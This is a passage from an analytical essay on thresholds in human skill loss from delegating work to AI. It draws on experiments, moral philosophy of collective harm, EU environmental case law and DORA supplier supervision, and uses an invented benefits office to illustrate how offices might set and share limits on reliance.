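*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest experimental evidence of a threshold in human behaviour. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who always used a different name.

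In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the members, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the others in each group adopted the new name. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

The method used by Centola and colleagues would carry over to AI better than their 25% threshold. They varied the size of the minority across comparable groups, including sizes just below and just above the point where their theory predicted a jump. Researchers could similarly vary how much different offices delegate to AI. But Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not universal. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%, and in their model the threshold rises with the number of past encounters people take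 into account.

The motives also differ. Participants gained only from matching a partner, whichever name they used, whereas a caseworker saves time by using AI even if no colleague does. AI can therefore spread through an office without a committed minority. The result might apply more closely to an office norm, such as whether colleagues expect each other to read the file before approving a proposal. In that case, a committed minority could also restore the norm. The experiment measured people's choices, so it provides no evidence about thresholds in the loss of skill.

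### How a real threshold can go undetected

Short records are the most common problem. By a standard approximation, the invented office would need about 35 monthly readings from before a slowdown and 35 from after it, or nearly six years of data, to have an even chance of detecting a fivefold fall in λ from 0.5 to 0.1. Weekly readings would shorten each period only to about 30 months, because a slow recovery takes just as long however often the office measures it. The calculation assumes perfect measurement, and errors in the readings would hide some of the correlation. Proverbio and colleagues found that reliable detection in simulated bee colonies also required longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have.

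The AI also changes while the office is measuring. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who repeatedly choose whether to delegate. Like Park and colleagues, it finds that better AI brings the threshold closer, and it adds that the AI's help can also appear beneficial for longer. If a supplier releases three new models in two years, the office's readings measure its distance from four different thresholds. Steady improvement in AI can also cause a false alarm. If unaided output drifts down a little each month, successive readings will resemble each other even though recovery has not slowed. Analysts can subtract the trend first, but Scheffer and colleagues note that the results then depend on how analysts subtract it. A simpler precaution is to keep one team on a fixed version of the AI for the whole study, where the supplier allows it.

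Some jumps happen without a gradual approach to the threshold. An office can be far from a threshold in March and cross it in April because its three best teachers left for another employer. A government ban or a much better model can also cause a sudden jump. Nothing would have slowed recovery beforehand, so even perfect data would have contained no warning.

Other thresholds come from rules, like the minimum of 10 recruits a year for the invented office's training course. The number of recruits can fall from 12 to 10 without changing how the office recovers from small shocks, but the course closes if it falls below 10. The office can find this kind of threshold by asking managers at what point they would close a course, cancel a contract or stop hiring. This takes an afternoon and is more reliable than a statistical signal.

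The office may also be measuring the wrong variables. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting parts, the slowdown may occur in a combination of variables that nobody is measuring, while stable movements in the others mask it. An office that tracked only speed could miss that caseworkers were taking longer to regain the habit of checking. The absence of a warning is therefore not evidence that a threshold is far away.

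### Telling a threshold from a steady decline

Park and colleagues looked for a threshold in existing data, the average mathematics scores from seven rounds of an international school test. The scores fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Their threshold model fitted better than a straight line, an exponential decline or a logistic one, but it beat the logistic model by only 1.7 points on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of less than 2 is too small to choose between models. The larger problem is that the scores fell by less than 6%, nowhere near a collapse, and all four models predict a mild decline in that range.

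The models disagree about what happens at higher levels of AI capability and after AI is removed, so those are the places to collect data. The same applies to delegation. These invented figures show the average number of cases a month that each caseworker could decide unaided after settling at a given delegation rate:

| Delegation rate | Steady decline | Jump without hysteresis | Jump with hysteresis |
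|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Back to 0.5 | 45 | 45 | 20 |

An office that has never gone above 0.5 can't tell the three columns apart, no matter how many readings it takes. Raising the rate to 0.7 distinguishes a steady decline from a jump, and returning to 0.5 shows whether there is hysteresis. A real study would also need several rates between 0.5 and 0.7, because a steep but continuous curve could pass through the same points as a jump.

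The office could run this test on two randomly chosen teams, setting their delegation rates by requiring independent checks on a fixed share of cases. One team stays at 0.5 throughout. The other spends nine months at 0.7 and then nine months back at 0.5. If both teams end with the same unaided skill, the period at 0.7 had no lasting effect on it. Any new AI model released during those 18 months would reach both teams, so it would be less likely to distort the comparison.

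If the second team is still behind at the end, the office needs to keep measuring until the team's skill stops rising, because a slow recovery looks like hysteresis at first. The test puts that team's skills at risk, so the team should be small and the office should have a plan for retraining it. But a small team can always ask colleagues who still know the work, so the test would miss any threshold that appears only when the whole office has delegated too much.

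## Whether to judge proportionality by the act, the total or the threshold

Suppose the invented benefits office has measured what AI adds to its output and how much unaided skill its caseworkers have lost, and has estimated, within a wide margin, where a threshold might lie. Its managers still have to decide whether the side effects are proportionate to the good the AI does, as the doctrine of double effect requires. They could apply that test to a single AI-assisted decision, to all the harm and good so far, to the distance left before a threshold, or to the policy that makes the AI available.

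### Four ways to weigh help

The case for weighing each act is that a caseworker deciding whether to ask the AI about one claim can change only that decision. If asking does more good than the harm it is likely to add, not asking leaves people worse off. Weighing each act also shows which uses of the AI to give up. A routine renewal exercises almost no skill, whereas a difficult disability claim may be the only one a recruit sees that month, so the office loses much more practice by delegating the disability claim. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) argue in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* that any theory of joint action must allow comparisons like this. On their view, our reasons to contribute to a shared effort must be proportional to the benefits we can expect from our own contribution. Otherwise the theory could not explain why organising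 a union is a better use of an evening than arguing with strangers online.

One reason to weigh the total is that people suffer from the accumulated damage. The total here means the damage still outstanding, not a count of AI-assisted decisions. A claimant who waits six weeks during an outage suffers from the whole loss of skill, and no single act of help explains the wait. In Park and colleagues' equations, the same increase in delegation also causes a greater loss of skill when people already delegate a lot, so an increment judged alone can look less harmful than it is.

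Weighing the distance to a threshold makes sense if nearly all the harm comes at one point. Help then does almost no harm while the office is far from the threshold, so rationing it from the start would deprive claimants of quick answers with almost no benefit. The same help can be reckless when the office is close to the threshold.

The case for weighing the policy is that people often choose a policy rather than decide on each act. An office buys a system and writes rules for its use, and a developer trains a model that will treat millions of similar requests in much the same way. Both should therefore compare what each possible policy would lead to. A policy can also include safeguards that no single act contains, such as a training course or a share of cases that people always decide without AI.

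### A million helpful acts

These approaches agree more often than one might expect. Suppose an AI system can perform a million helpful acts, each doing 1 unit of good. The only harm is a single loss of 5 million units if the number of acts reaches a threshold. Suppose also that nobody regains lost skill, so the number of acts can stand in for the damage. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

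| Where the threshold lies | Weighing each act | Weighing the whole million |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be at any of the million acts | Expected harm of 5 against 1 of good, so refuse | 5 million against 1 million, so refuse |
| 10% chance that it exists, and then equally likely to be at any act | 0.5 against 1, so help | 500,000 against 1 million, so help |
| Certain to be at act 800,000 | Help 799,999 times, then stop | 5 million against 1 million, so refuse |

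In the top row, each act has a one-in-a-million chance, judged from the start, of being the one that crosses the threshold. Its expected harm is a millionth of 5 million, or 5, so the help already fails the per-act test. If there is only a 10% chance that a threshold exists, the expected harm is a tenth as large and the help passes. As acts go by without a crossing, fewer remain that could cross the threshold, so the next act becomes slightly more dangerous. But its expected harm rises only to about 0.56 by the last act, which still passes.

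In these two rows, weighing the acts one by one gives the same answer as weighing them together, because the total is one act's harm and good multiplied by a million. At the start, the answer under both methods would change at a 20% chance that the threshold exists.

Weighing each act and weighing the total give different results when the threshold is certain to be at act 800,000. Weighing each act does better in this case. It produces 799,999 units of good and no harm, while refusing all million acts produces no good. Weighing the total goes wrong because it treats the choice as all or nothing. If the office compared the totals for every possible stopping point, it would also stop at 799,999.

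A threshold therefore does not by itself rule out judging proportionality act by act. The distance to the threshold changes each act's expected harm, which is zero for the first 799,999 acts and 5 million for the next one, so it does not need to be weighed separately.

### When judging act by act goes wrong

Someone who wrongly rounds a one-in-a-million chance down to zero would permit every act in the top row, for a net loss of 4 million. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls ignoring such chances a mistake in moral mathematics. In his example, nuclear engineers disregard any risk of one in a million or less. If each component of a reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are many components in many reactors, a catastrophe will come fairly soon. Parfit accepts that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it affects very many people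 or when people will take it very many times.

Parfit applies the same multiplication to voting. Suppose a vote in a large, closely contested American state has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans. The expected benefit of voting is then twice the average benefit to one American, so voting is worthwhile if that average is more than half the burden of voting.

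Act-by-act judgement also fails when warnings arrive late. The invented office uses AI in 8,000 cases a month, so it would reach the threshold, act 800,000, after 100 months. If it runs a withdrawal drill at the end of each year, the drill in month 96 comes 32,000 acts before the threshold, and the next, in month 108, comes 64,000 acts after it. Caseworkers who relied on the latest drill would have no reason to refuse any of the acts between the two drills. The office could work out the date from its own pace if it knew where the threshold was, but if it relies on the drills to reveal the threshold, it will find out eight months late.

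A third problem is that an actor may see only part of the total. Suppose four AI suppliers each provide 250,000 of the million acts. Each knows that the threshold is at 800,000 but counts only its own acts, so none ever believes it is closer than 550,000 acts away, and together they cross it. Their error is to mistake their own count for the total. A supplier that knew just as little about the others but admitted it, and considered every final total up to a million equally likely, would give each of its acts a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. The expected harm would be 5 again, and the supplier would refuse.

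The hardest case for act-by-act judgement is a single model that makes the same choice everywhere. Suppose one model receives all million requests, cannot see the count and helps every time. Removing any one act would leave 999,999, still far past the threshold, so each act considered alone does 1 unit of good and makes no difference to the harm. All million acts pass the test, but together they produce a net loss of 4 million units.

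A blog post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), argues that in some cases of this kind it is sensible to excuse a person if everyone else is certain to bring about the bad outcome whatever that person does. The fault then lies with the others. A developer cannot use this defence for its own model, because the developer is also responsible for all the other acts.

Comparing policies solves the problem. Refusing every request would avoid the loss but do no good. If the model refused 21% of requests at random, it would help about 790,000 times. The total would rarely differ from that by more than about 1,000, so there would be practically no risk of reaching 800,000. Refusing the least valuable 21% would be better still. Nobody could find either policy by asking what one act adds while assuming the model will help with all the others.

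### Harm that no single act seems to make

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether an act can be wrong because of a harm that would have happened anyway, or that is too small for anyone to notice. In Parfit's best-known example, the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims, each wired to a machine. Every torturer presses a button once, which turns the switch on all thousand machines by one step. No victim can feel the difference from a single step, but once everyone has pressed, all the victims are in severe pain. It would be absurd to conclude that none of the torturers acted wrongly.

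Parfit offers two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer slightly harms each of a thousand people, and these harms add up to a great deal of suffering. The other is that each torturer belongs to a group whose members together inflict severe pain, even if no member makes anyone worse off.

In other cases, the individual harms are small but perceptible. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a hundred people by twenty seconds each, or a thousand people by two seconds each. Either way, other people lose about 33 minutes in total. Most people would dismiss such delays as trivial, but if every commuter drives for that reason, everyone is late. In 1984 Parfit recommended a moral test based on the total, which asks whether an act will be "one of a set of acts that will together harm other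 people".

Parfit preferred it partly because of a variation with a single torturer. One morning the victims are already in pain from natural causes, at about the level that 500 steps would produce, and only one torturer presses the button. That press has the same effect as a single press on an ordinary day, yet many people think this torturer does nothing wrong. If they are right, the size of the harm one torturer adds cannot explain why the torturers act wrongly on other days. Parfit was inclined to think that the lone torturer does act wrongly, but wanted a test that did not depend on that judgment.

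Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdraws the appeal to groups and says of the earlier argument that "the mistake was mine". The effects of single acts can explain all these cases more simply. The appeal to groups also depends on these effects, because deciding who belongs to a harmful group requires first asking whose acts have any effect. In a revised version of Parfit's lone-torturer case, the machines are already half primed, either by other torturers or by a flash of lightning. The victims suffer the same either way. By the same reasoning, if half of the invented office's skill is already gone, the harm of delegating the next hard claim does not depend on whether AI or a wave of retirements caused the loss.

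The draft also distinguishes an act's marginal effect, which is what it adds given everything else, from the average effect of all such acts. Parfit imagines people pouring pints of water into a cart that will carry it to wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives every man the same extra amount until the cart is full, and any more overflows. Similarly, dividing the total harm from reliance by the number of acts can give a badly wrong estimate of the harm from the next act. The estimate would be too high for an office far from a threshold and much too low for an office about to cross one.

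Another of Parfit's examples helps with thresholds whose position nobody knows. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and the water is rising. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing another does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Rescuers should close the third, even though they know one of the other two would save all ten. Similarly, an office that stops well short of an uncertain threshold will nearly always turn out to have refused some harmless help, but that does not make its decision wrong.

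### Whether tiny chances add up to the average harm

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) gives the fullest defence of weighing single acts. It considers buying a factory-farmed chicken from a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Each purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so its expected effect is one chicken's suffering. If this outweighs the pleasure of eating the chicken, the purchase fails the proportionality test even though it probably changes nothing. The size of the batch doesn't affect this result, because a larger batch lowers the chance of harm and raises the amount of harm by the same factor.

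Kagan adds that a purchase makes a difference only if the final total is an exact multiple of 25, in which case any one buyer could have prevented an order by not buying. If 67 people buy chickens in a day, the butcher orders two more crates, as he would have with 66 buyers, so nobody's purchase made a difference, including the fiftieth. The single model that always helps is in the position of the 67 buyers, except that the buyers do not know how many others there will be.

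The answer changes when people know whether their act will cross the threshold. Kagan imagines a light on the counter that is green while purchases are harmless and turns yellow when the next one will trigger an order. A customer who sees green can buy freely, but one who sees yellow knows that buying will cause 25 more chickens to suffer. This case has the same structure as the known threshold at act 800,000.

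Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often know enough to see that they are nowhere near a threshold. In one example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. For the expected effect of one purchase to match the average effect, about one extra shirt, the purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the extra 5,000. The real chance is far smaller, because sales have never come close to 18,000. Budolfson argues that real supply chains also contain slack, such as unsold meat that goes into dog food, and that this slack almost always absorbs the effect of one purchase. If so, an act's expected harm can be close to zero even when the average harm of all such acts is large.

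Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, accepts that this can happen but doubts that it usually does. Slack moves thresholds further apart without removing them, and the effect of crossing one can be larger in proportion to its rarity. Budolfson also gives the reader Richard's sales history and the exact trigger, but in the chicken industry even experts could not say where the thresholds are, especially over the long run, when lower profits may lead some farmers to leave the business. Hedden concludes that Kagan's argument largely holds in real cases because people don't know where the thresholds are.

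Both situations can occur in the invented office. Managers know that the training course closes if fewer than 10 recruits a year need it. If 30 need it and the number has been steady for years, delegating one more claim barely endangers the course, just as one more sale barely affects Richard's printing. But nobody has located a threshold in the loss of skill, so Budolfson's argument gives the office no reason to assume it is far from one. The office would need measurements to justify treating help as nearly harmless to skill.

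Another objection is that a single act barely changes when a threshold is crossed. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, discusses the argument that if one car journey pushes the world's emissions over a threshold, someone else's would have done so a moment later, so the journey changes the timing by too little to matter. Nefsky answers that emissions may one day peak, and if the peak falls exactly on a threshold, every journey will have made a difference, though this is very unlikely. Similarly, if the invented office will keep delegating 8,000 cases a month whatever happens, one more case brings a threshold forward by about five minutes. Single acts matter much more if the growth will stop somewhere near the threshold, and whether it stops depends on policy.

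Philosophers also dispute whether every collective harm has a trigger. Kagan argues that every such harm must have one. In his argument, the victim of a torture machine is asked "Are you in pain?" after each of a thousand switches is flipped. The answer is no at the start and yes at the end, so it has to change at some switch, and that switch makes a perceptible difference. According to Hedden, Nefsky has accused Kagan of simply dismissing the Sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) finds problems in two versions of Kagan's argument. One version assumes that a person who cannot perceive the difference between A and B, or between B and C, also cannot perceive the difference between A and C.

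Hedden offers a repair that does not depend on what the victim notices. If each state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be as painful as the first, which is false. So at least one switch must make the pain worse, even if the victim cannot tell which. This dispute matters less for reliance than for pain, because an office can count undecided claims and the days claimants wait even if a caseworker does not notice becoming slower.

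### Helping too much

Nefsky's own objection to weighing single acts uses two imaginary people. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for frequent weekend breaks and drives a large car along a scenic road most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, nearly always walks, cycles or takes public transport, and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. Suppose that one of Lavish's Sunday drives and one of Green's trips produce the same emissions and pleasure. The expected harm and benefit are then equal, so weighing each act must either permit both or forbid both. Permitting both would mean that Lavish does nothing wrong by living as she does, and forbidding both would mean that Green does wrong by driving to a hike. Nefsky finds both implausible.

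Nefsky instead proposes an imperfect obligation, a duty to avoid acting in the harmful way too much of the time. Green can take her trip because her overall emissions stay low, while Lavish fails in her duty because of what she does over months and years. Nefsky doesn't specify how much is too much, leaving that to particular theories. Nye and colleagues reply that defenders of weighing acts have good answers to both halves of the dilemma, and that Nefsky's own account of our reasons to help faces a similar dilemma.

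An imperfect duty would suit the invented office well. Suppose one caseworker delegates every hard claim, while another decides nearly all of them by hand and asks the AI about one on a busy Friday. It would be odd to criticise the second caseworker for that one claim. But the example differs importantly from climate change, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, whereas the harm of missing a chance to practise depends on how much other practice a person gets. A caseworker who still decides most hard claims loses very little by skipping one, but one who has almost stopped may lose the last practice that maintained the skill. Weighing each act can therefore distinguish these two cases, provided that someone measures how much each act harms that particular person's skill.

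Kagan considers three alternatives to weighing individual acts: asking "What if everyone did that?", following the rules that would have the best results if everyone obeyed them, and giving groups duties of their own. He sets the first two aside because they can condemn an act that does no harm. Group duties leave it unclear what a member should do when the group's duty conflicts with the member's own. These problems are serious for a shopper, who controls one purchase, but they hardly arise for an AI developer or the head of the invented office, because choosing a policy is a single act with a million effects. Either of them can weigh the policy and still hold that acts should be judged by their own consequences.

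### Whether past losses count

Suppose a late warning or a mistake has let the million acts pass the threshold, with 200,000 still to come. Someone who weighs only what the next act will add would permit the rest, because the 5 million is lost either way. Someone who weighs the running total would refuse, because the harm so far is much greater than all the good the acts could do.

Philosophers have faced the same question about war. Jeff McMahan's *Proportionality and Time*, David Rodin's *The War Trap* and Darrel Moellendorf's *Two Doctrines of Jus ex Bello*, all from 2015, examine the ethics of continuing or ending a war. One issue is whether past deaths count against fighting on. On a forward-looking view, they do not, because stopping cannot bring anyone back, so leaders should compare only future deaths with what the war can still achieve. On a quota view, the war's aim can justify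 only a limited total number of deaths, and each death counts toward that limit.

Suppose a war's aim is important enough to justify up to 10,000 civilian deaths. Leaders expect 6,000 and begin. After 6,000 people have died, the aim is still out of reach, and the leaders expect that achieving it will take another 6,000 deaths. On the forward-looking view, they may continue, because 6,000 is less than 10,000. If the same thing happens again, 18,000 people will have died for an aim that could never have justified more than 10,000, although every decision was justified when the leaders made it.

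A quota would have stopped them at the second decision, but it can also block an aim that is worth far more than the remaining deaths. If 9,900 people have died and 200 more deaths would certainly achieve the aim, a quota of 10,000 forbids finishing, and the 9,900 will have died for nothing.

The total harm from the series of decisions exceeds what could be justified because the leaders count the same good each time. Help from AI is usually different, since each AI-assisted decision benefits a new claimant and the total good grows along with the harm. But the same problem can still arise. Suppose managers in the invented office would have given up the capacity to decide up to 2,000 cases a month unaided in return for the 3,000 extra cases that AI promised. With the first version of the system, they lose 1,250 cases of unaided capacity, and the system does not work. Fixing it will mean losing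 another 1,250. At each stage, it seems reasonable to lose 1,250 cases to gain 3,000, so they go ahead twice and lose 2,500, which is more than they would have agreed to at the start.

The forward-looking view seems right about what can no longer change, but past losses still matter in two ways. First, they are evidence of how reliable the estimates are. Leaders who have twice predicted 6,000 deaths and been wrong should not trust the same prediction a third time, and managers should be equally suspicious of a supplier whose last two upgrades did more damage than promised. Second, some losses can be reversed. If caseworkers could still relearn their work, another year of full delegation would delay their recovery, and the office should count that delay as a new harm. The remaining 200,000 acts add no further harm only if the office cannot recover what it has lost.

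Losses that will later be past matter most when people choose a policy, before a war or a large AI project begins, because the whole possible total still lies in the future. Even people who consider only the future can therefore take into account, before they start, that a series of reasonable extensions might end in a result they would reject.

### How environmental law adds up small increments

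Environmental law has had to deal with harms that build up through many separate permissions. Article 6(3) of the European Union's 1992 Habitats Directive requires a public authority to fully assess any plan or project likely to have a significant effect on a natural site the directive protects, either alone or "in combination" with others. A developer therefore cannot avoid scrutiny just because its own contribution is small.

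A 2017 judgment of the High Court in London shows how much this can matter. Ashdown Forest, in south-east England, contains protected heathland that nitrogen from vehicle exhausts can damage. Lewes District Council and the South Downs National Park Authority had drawn up a joint housing plan that would add about 190 vehicles a day to a road through the forest, far below the 1,000 that planners used as the threshold for closer study. But the neighbouring district of Wealden had a plan that would add about 950, which brought the combined increase to about 1,140 and over the threshold.

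Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, had thought the authorities could compare each plan with the threshold of 1,000 separately. Wealden District Council challenged this, and the judge, Mr Justice Jay, agreed that it made no sense to ignore the combined figure when the authorities knew both numbers. The court quashed part of the joint plan.

The figure of 1,000 vehicles was a screening level. Nobody had shown that the heath would suddenly deteriorate above that level, and the court did not find that 1,140 would damage it. The court required the authorities to add the increments together before deciding whether to look more closely. This modest use of the total avoids some of the problems of judging each act separately. Authorities cannot dismiss a contribution merely because it is small, and they have to consider the total before they give permission, rather than after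 damage appears.

The Directive is stricter than proportionality in one respect. After a full assessment, an authority may normally approve a plan only if it is sure the plan will not harm the site's integrity. Benefits such as new housing can outweigh the harm only under an exception, which requires that there is no alternative, the public interest is overriding and the authority compensates for the damage. Such a rule would be too strict for most AI help, because some loss of practice is almost unavoidable and often does little harm.

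Adding up increments was also easier in Ashdown Forest than it would be for AI. Both plans affected the same heath, and planners could express both in vehicles per day. If three departments of the invented office each bought an AI system that slightly reduced what their staff could do unaided, no law would require anyone to add up the three losses, and the departments might not measure them in the same unit.

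## Setting a limit on reliance and sharing it

A limit is a level that an institution chooses, whereas a threshold exists whether or not anyone knows where it is. A bridge that would collapse under 60 tonnes may have a posted limit of 20. A 21-tonne load need not damage the bridge, but posting the best estimate of the breaking point, 60 tonnes, would leave no room for error. The 1,000 vehicles a day in the Ashdown Forest case was a limit in this sense, and so is the minimum number of human seats that RAND's researchers suggest for important committees.

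### How wide the safety margin should be

In Park and colleagues' first equation, long-run skill falls to zero once the delegation rate reaches α/(α + β), where α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. This threshold is about 0.76 with the values they estimated. Their 95% interval for α runs from 0.008 to 0.038, so if β stays at 0.004, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.008/0.012 = 0.67 to 0.038/0.042 = 0.90.

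Suppose the invented benefits office uses these figures to set a limit. It starts from the lowest plausible threshold, 0.67, and subtracts how far its delegation rate could rise before the office stopped it. The rate has been rising by 0.01 a month. The office measures it every three months and needs another three to change its procedures, so the rate could overshoot the limit by 0.06. That leaves about 0.61, which the office rounds down to 0.60. It now delegates 5,000 of its 10,000 monthly cases, so it could delegate 1,000 more before reaching the limit.

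The margin also has to cover errors in measuring the delegation rate. If an office believes its rate is 0.60, but staff approved 700 of the cases it counts as independently checked after only a glance, its actual rate is already 0.67.

This example illustrates a method and shouldn't be used to set a real limit, because the value of α comes from national mathematics scores. The calculation also holds the delegation rate fixed. If people can delegate more, the dividing line can be as low as 0.33, which the invented office passed long ago.

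Avoiding zero skill is also a very modest aim. At a delegation rate of 0.60, the equation gives a long-run skill of 0.54 with the central value of α, but only 0.25 with the lowest. An office that wanted to be fairly sure of keeping skill at 0.7 could delegate at most about 0.37 of its cases, even before adding a margin.

A cautious limit also creates extra work. If the true threshold is 0.90, a limit of 0.60 means the invented office checks up to 3,000 cases a month that it could have delegated. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly seven people. Better measurement would reduce this extra work. If new data raised the lowest plausible threshold from 0.67 to 0.75, the office could raise its limit to 0.69 and save up to 300 hours of checking a month.

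### Three suppliers and one limit

Three suppliers now each offer the invented office a feature that would let caseworkers approve another 400 cases a month without a check. Each supplier compares its own 400 with the room for 1,000 and concludes that its feature is safe. Together the features would add 1,200 cases and take the delegation rate to 0.62. That is still below 0.67, so the margin is enough to cover the mistake, but with five such suppliers the rate would reach 0.70.

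To prevent this, somebody has to keep a shared record of how much of the limit each supplier has used and how much remains. Suppliers must consult it before they release a feature. This is easy within one office, where every case passes through the same case-management system. No such system exists across 50 offices or a whole industry, so somebody has to require reports.

The office must also decide how to divide the reliance it allows among the three features. Suppose they cover renewals, changes of income and disability claims, and save 10, 20 and 40 minutes per case, respectively.

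| Rule for dividing the room (invented office) | Renewals | Income changes | Disability claims | Hours saved a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 333 | 333 | 333 | 389 |
| First come, first served, in this order | 400 | 400 | 200 | 333 |
| Most time saved | 200 | 400 | 400 | 433 |
| Most time saved, with each disability claim counting as five cases | 400 | 400 | 40 | 227 |

Equal shares are simple and suppliers may find them fair, but they don't reflect what each feature is worth. First come, first served gives every supplier a reason to release its feature before testing of the feature is finished. Ranking by time saved brings the most help, but it hands AI all 400 disability claims, the cases that caseworkers most need for practice.

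The last rule best suits the limit's purpose, which is to protect skill. It counts a disability claim as five cases on the assumption that deciding one gives five times as much practice. The office would have to test that assumption. The rule also saves 206 fewer hours a month than ranking by time alone.

The office could also let suppliers trade their shares. The supplier whose feature saved the most time could then afford to pay the most, so the office would not have to estimate the savings itself. But suppliers have no reason to consider lost practice when they trade unless the account already weights it, and a rich supplier could buy all the shares and deepen the office's provider lock-in.

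### Why people fail to hold back

A shared account shows suppliers when they should hold back, but they may not if nobody knows where the threshold is. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with groups of ten. Each person could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool, and everyone lost €15 if the pool fell short of a threshold. When the players knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. When they knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, contributions collapsed and the groups fell well short. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

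The incentives explain the contrast. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the pool stands at 149, giving one more chip saves its owner €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the giver, whom the chip could cost €1, but €1.50 to all ten players together. Each player therefore has a reason to keep a chip that the group would want them to give.

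In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost never when it was wide, and behaviour changed markedly at a width in between. The same arithmetic may explain this, since one more chip is worth €1.50 to its owner in a range of 10 chips, which is more than it costs, but only 75 cents in a range of 20.

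The estimated threshold in the invented office runs from 0.67 to 0.90, a range of about 2,300 cases a month. A supplier that held back a single case would certainly lose the revenue from it but would barely change the chance of crossing the threshold. Better measurement could narrow the range, but it would probably have to narrow it a great deal to give suppliers a reason to hold back.

An enforced limit could work sooner. Suppose the office's contracts suspend all new features as soon as the total passes 6,000 cases. The suppliers then know where the limit is and that they will lose by crossing it, even though the threshold in skill is as uncertain as before. This works only if they believe the office will suspend the features. AI suppliers have much more at stake than Barrett and Dannenberg's players, who risked small sums, but they can sign binding contracts, while the players could only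 make non-binding pledges.

### A shared account for banks and their suppliers

The closest existing model is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. The Act requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for information and communications technology and to report to its supervisor at least once a year. The firm must mark the contracts that support critical or important functions. Before signing such a contract, it must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on the same supplier, or a closely connected one, for other work.

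Supervisors pool the registers to find suppliers that matter to the whole industry. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets three numerical tests, and a supplier must meet all of them:

| Test | What a supplier must meet |
|---|---|
| Reach | At least 10% of the firms in one category, such as banks, use it for critical or important functions, and these firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets |
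| Importance of its customers | They include institutions whose failure could damage the financial system, for example one global bank of this kind or three smaller ones |
| Substitutability | At least 10% of the firms in a category have no alternative with enough capacity, or would find it "highly difficult" to move to one |

In a second step, the authorities assess suppliers that meet these tests on factors that are harder to measure, such as how badly a failure would disrupt customers and how much those customers depend on one another.

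The first test measures usage share, and the third roughly measures how hard the supplier is to replace. The authorities are looking for dependence, not just heavy use, so a supplier that half of Europe's banks use but could all replace within a week would not qualify. The 10% figure is a chosen limit, and passing it leads to closer supervision, not a ban. A supervisor can request information, inspect the supplier and issue recommendations, but DORA does not limit how many banks may use one supplier.

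The tests can also miss combined reliance on several suppliers, as happened with the three suppliers in the invented office. If three AI companies each served a different 9% of banks, none would meet the first test, although 27% of banks would be relying on them. DORA partly addresses this by requiring the authorities to assess subcontractors too. If all three companies were reselling the same developer's model, the authorities could assess that developer directly. But if the three models were separate and all ran short of computing power in the same week, the authorities would have had no warning from the tests.

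In November 2025, the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities designated 19 critical third-party providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom (European Supervisory Authorities, *List of designated CTPPs*, 2025). The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) noted that some suppliers missing from the list arguably met the criteria, and that a global outage on the day it was published had shown how much firms depend on the wider network of suppliers.

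Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list. Officials said at a Paris conference on December 2, 2026 that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but the authorities have set no timetable. DORA does, however, allow any supplier to apply for designation, and the authorities must then decide within six months.

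Until then, financial firms remain responsible for their own dependence on AI. For every critical or important function, they must have an exit plan, review it periodically and test it sufficiently. They must also identify alternatives and be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business or harming service to clients. Contracts must include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the European Central Bank has also advised firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions.

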